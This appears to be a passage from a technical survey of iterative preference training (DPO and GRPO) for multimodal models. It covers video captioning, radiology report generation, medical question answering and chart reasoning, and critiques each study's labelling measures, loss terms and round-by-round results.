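Unlike a count of false claims, this measure doesn't always favour leaving things out. Suppose the model gives a probability of $p$ that an event happened. Leaving the event out adds $p$ errors on average, and mentioning it adds $1-p$, so mentioning it is better whenever $p$ is above one half. Adding invented events raises a caption's error rate, so a caption doesn't score better just by being longer.

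The measure has its own weaknesses. It penalises a wrong event as much as a missing one, so if a model detects that the woman did something with her umbrella but not what, guessing that she opened it scores no worse than leaving the event out. It also counts a real event as invented if the reference omits it.

Each round lasts 1,000 updates. The researchers then merge the trained LoRA matrices into the model, add new ones and reset the reference model. They argue that one long round on fixed data works poorly because the policy moves too far from the reference model. To keep later rounds from stalling, they add a loss term that raises the probability of the reference captions. The printed loss gives this term the wrong sign, which would lower that probability, but the paper describes the term as ordinary imitation, so the intention is clear. Multi-round training reduced captioning errors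 by 28%.

*Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning* (2024), an earlier paper on the multi-round method, also considered repetition when choosing pairs. This seems sensible, because preference training has often led to repetitive text elsewhere.

Some video work still labels preferences from text. In *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* (2026), a captioning model writes 20 captions per clip, and a judge compares them with a reference caption without checking the clip again. The judge picks one chosen caption and three rejected ones: the caption with the worst visual errors, the one with the worst sound errors, and the one with the worst timing or synchronisation errors. The paper uses these pairs for a single stage of DPO, but an iterative version could use the same three categories to track which kinds of error remain after each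 round.

### Audio

No published work seems to repeat DPO on fresh answers from an audio-language model. The closest recent methods, *EvoAudio* (2026) and *AudioRSI* (2026), use GRPO. In each of its 13 rounds, *EvoAudio* tests two new checkpoints against the previous model on held-out questions. *TangoFlux* (2024) repeats DPO with new samples, but its model generates audio from text.

### Radiology reports

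*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that general methods for reducing object hallucination do not apply directly to medical data. A chest X-ray has no everyday objects to count, so the labeller has to check findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung, along with their location and severity.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation*, used three automatic measures to label the reports. Each compares a generated report with the radiologist's:

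- **RadGraph F1** measures the overlap in clinical findings and the relations between them.
- **GREEN** uses a language model to find errors and gives priority to those that could affect treatment.
- **RadCliQ** combines four similarity measures, with weights fitted to errors that people marked in reports. Lower is better.

An F1 score penalises omissions as well as inventions. With $TP$ correct findings, $FP$ invented ones and $FN$ missing ones, it is:

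$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Suppose the radiologist lists an enlarged heart, fluid beside the left lung, a nodule in the right lung and a healed rib fracture. Report A leaves out the nodule. Report B includes all four findings but invents a collapsed lung:

| Report | Correct | Missing | Invented | False-claim score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.89 |

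A labeller that counts false claims would choose A, but B has the higher F1 score. A missed nodule may delay treatment for cancer, and an invented collapse may lead to an unnecessary procedure. F1 gives every finding equal weight, so missing the old fracture would lower the score as much as missing the nodule. GREEN is designed to avoid this problem.

#### How the pairs are made

The model has only 230 million parameters and could not write varied reports about the same image. Xiao and colleagues therefore had it write reports for the training X-rays, removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest by disease. The highest-scoring reports in each group became chosen responses. The rejected response for each image was a random lower-ranked report from the same group, which the model had written for a different X-ray.

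Each pair therefore contrasts reports on two different X-rays, which may teach the model to match a report to its image. But the rejected report may not contain an error that the model would make on the chosen report's X-ray, which weakens the usual argument for on-policy rejected responses. X-rays that the model describes badly also rarely supply a chosen response, so the method may do little for the hardest cases.

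Each of three rounds uses 10,000 pairs per measure. To combine the measures, the researchers give measure $k$ a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen report's log-ratio minus the rejected report's, and $\Delta R_j$ the difference in implicit reward after ordinary DPO on measure $j$. The loss for a pair labelled with measure $k$ is:

$$\mathcal{L}_k=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\Delta-\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\,\Delta R_j}{w_k}\right)$$

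If the other two measures also favour the chosen report, the subtraction makes the loss larger, so training pushes the two reports further apart. If they favour the rejected report, training pushes the two apart less strongly. When $w_k=1$, the loss is the standard DPO loss. The model receives the weights as an extra input, so a user can change the balance after training.

#### Results by round

Xiao and colleagues tested the model on MIMIC-CXR, whose training set supplied the pairs, and on IU-Xray, which supplied none. With equal weights, the results were:

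| Stage | MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph F1 | MIMIC-CXR, GREEN | MIMIC-CXR, RadCliQ | IU-Xray, RadGraph F1 | IU-Xray, GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.227 | 0.289 | 2.77 | 0.274 | 0.457 |
| Round 1 | 0.244 | 0.323 | 2.65 | 0.281 | 0.467 |
| Round 2 | 0.251 | 0.325 | 2.63 | 0.291 | 0.484 |
| Round 3 | 0.254 | 0.327 | 2.61 | 0.305 | 0.512 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the first round produced nearly 90% of the gain in GREEN. On IU-Xray, each round improved the two scores more than the one before, so further rounds might have helped.

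The headline comparison with other systems takes each score from the weighting that did best on that measure, so no single setting achieved all of them. For example, the setting with the best RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR (0.273) had a GREEN score of only 0.324. With equal weights, the model scored about the same as MPO, the group's earlier method, on RadGraph F1 (0.254 against 0.257) and GREEN (0.327 against 0.324).

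The same measures labelled the preference pairs and made up most of the evaluation. CheXbert F1, which compares disease labels and was not used directly to rank the pairs, rose from 0.476 to 0.504 on MIMIC-CXR. It is only a partly independent check, because RadCliQ includes a related measure. No radiologists rated the reports, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not match what clinicians need.

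### Medical questions and a single-pass control

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinCoT*, trained LLaVA-Med, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, in four rounds, each with a different part of the training data. For comparison, they also trained a version on preference pairs that were all generated by the original model in one pass. Most studies of photographs lack this comparison.

The model reasons in three steps. At each step, an image tool marks regions linked to possible diseases, and the model writes a candidate continuation for each region. Two medical language models score the candidates from 0 to 1, also taking into account how well the reasoning continues from each one. The final score is the average of the two, reduced when they disagree:

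$$s=\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}\,e^{-|s_1-s_2|}$$

Two scores of 0.9 combine to 0.9, but scores of 1.0 and 0.8 combine to 0.74 because the evaluators disagree. This penalty doesn't help when both evaluators make the same error. Both are text-only models, so they can check whether the reasoning sounds clinically correct, but not whether the scan supports it. Judging a video from a summary has the same weakness.

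The results, without any fine-tuning before DPO, were:

| Test | Original model | Single pass | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, open questions (recall) | 44.26 | 49.97 | 53.73 |
| SLAKE, closed questions (accuracy) | 61.30 | 69.83 | 73.41 |
| VQA-RAD, open questions (recall) | 29.24 | 30.23 | 33.15 |
| VQA-RAD, closed questions (accuracy) | 63.97 | 60.75 | 65.88 |
| IU-Xray reports (BLEU) | 14.56 | 21.84 | 24.96 |

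Four rounds beat the single pass by three to five points on every test. If both versions went over their pairs the same number of times, they had about the same number of updates, so the gap is good evidence that fresh answers helped. But the single pass made the model worse on closed VQA-RAD questions, so this recipe may depend on fresh data more than others do.

The tests don't measure hallucination directly. BLEU counts matching words and phrases, so "no pleural effusion" gets credit for sharing words with "pleural effusion", even though it means the opposite. Liu and colleagues compare only final models, so it's unclear which of the four rounds mattered most.

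### Reasoning chains with a checkable answer

When a question about an image has a known answer, such as the value of a bar in a chart, the labeller can compare the model's final answer with the correct one instead of judging the image. *Insight-V* (Dong, Liu et al., 2024) used such answers to label long chains of reasoning. One model writes the reasoning, and a second decides how much of it to use when giving the final answer.

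In each of three rounds, the reasoning model writes 16 chains per question. A language model such as Qwen2.5-72B scores all the chains together, using the question and the correct answer. Chains that score above 85 can be chosen responses. The rejected response is a chain that scores about 25, rather than the worst one, to keep the model from overfitting to obvious faults. Each round trains the model on about 15,000 pairs, with DPO and a standard fine-tuning term.

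A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. If three people are waiting at a bus stop, a model that counts two adults and an imaginary child still gets the right number. Suppose a model answering a question with four options misreads the image in 30% of its reasoning chains and then guesses at random, while its other chains are all correct. About 10% of the chains with the right answer contain a misreading. On a harder question, where the model misreads the image 90% of the time, the figure is 69%. Scoring the whole chain helps only if the labeller can recognise the false step, which is difficult without the image.

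The gains from repeated rounds were small. The average over four reasoning benchmarks was 62.1 before DPO, 62.7 after one round and 63.3 after three. The two later rounds raised the score on MMStar from 59.9 to 61.5 but lowered it on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, from 50.8 to 50.2. The later rounds also tripled the amount of preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh chains. One round on the same number of pairs from RLAIF-V raised the average to only 62.3, which suggests that pairs designed to correct descriptions do little for reasoning.

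The same group has since moved away from iterative DPO. In *Insight-V++*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that DPO's off-policy nature limited the first system, even though it sampled new chains every round. They replaced DPO with two variants of GRPO and extended the system to video. Checkable answers suit GRPO because they supply its rewards directly. The new system improved on its starting model by an average of 6.9% on six video benchmarks. But the researchers also changed the base model and the training data, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the switch from DPO.
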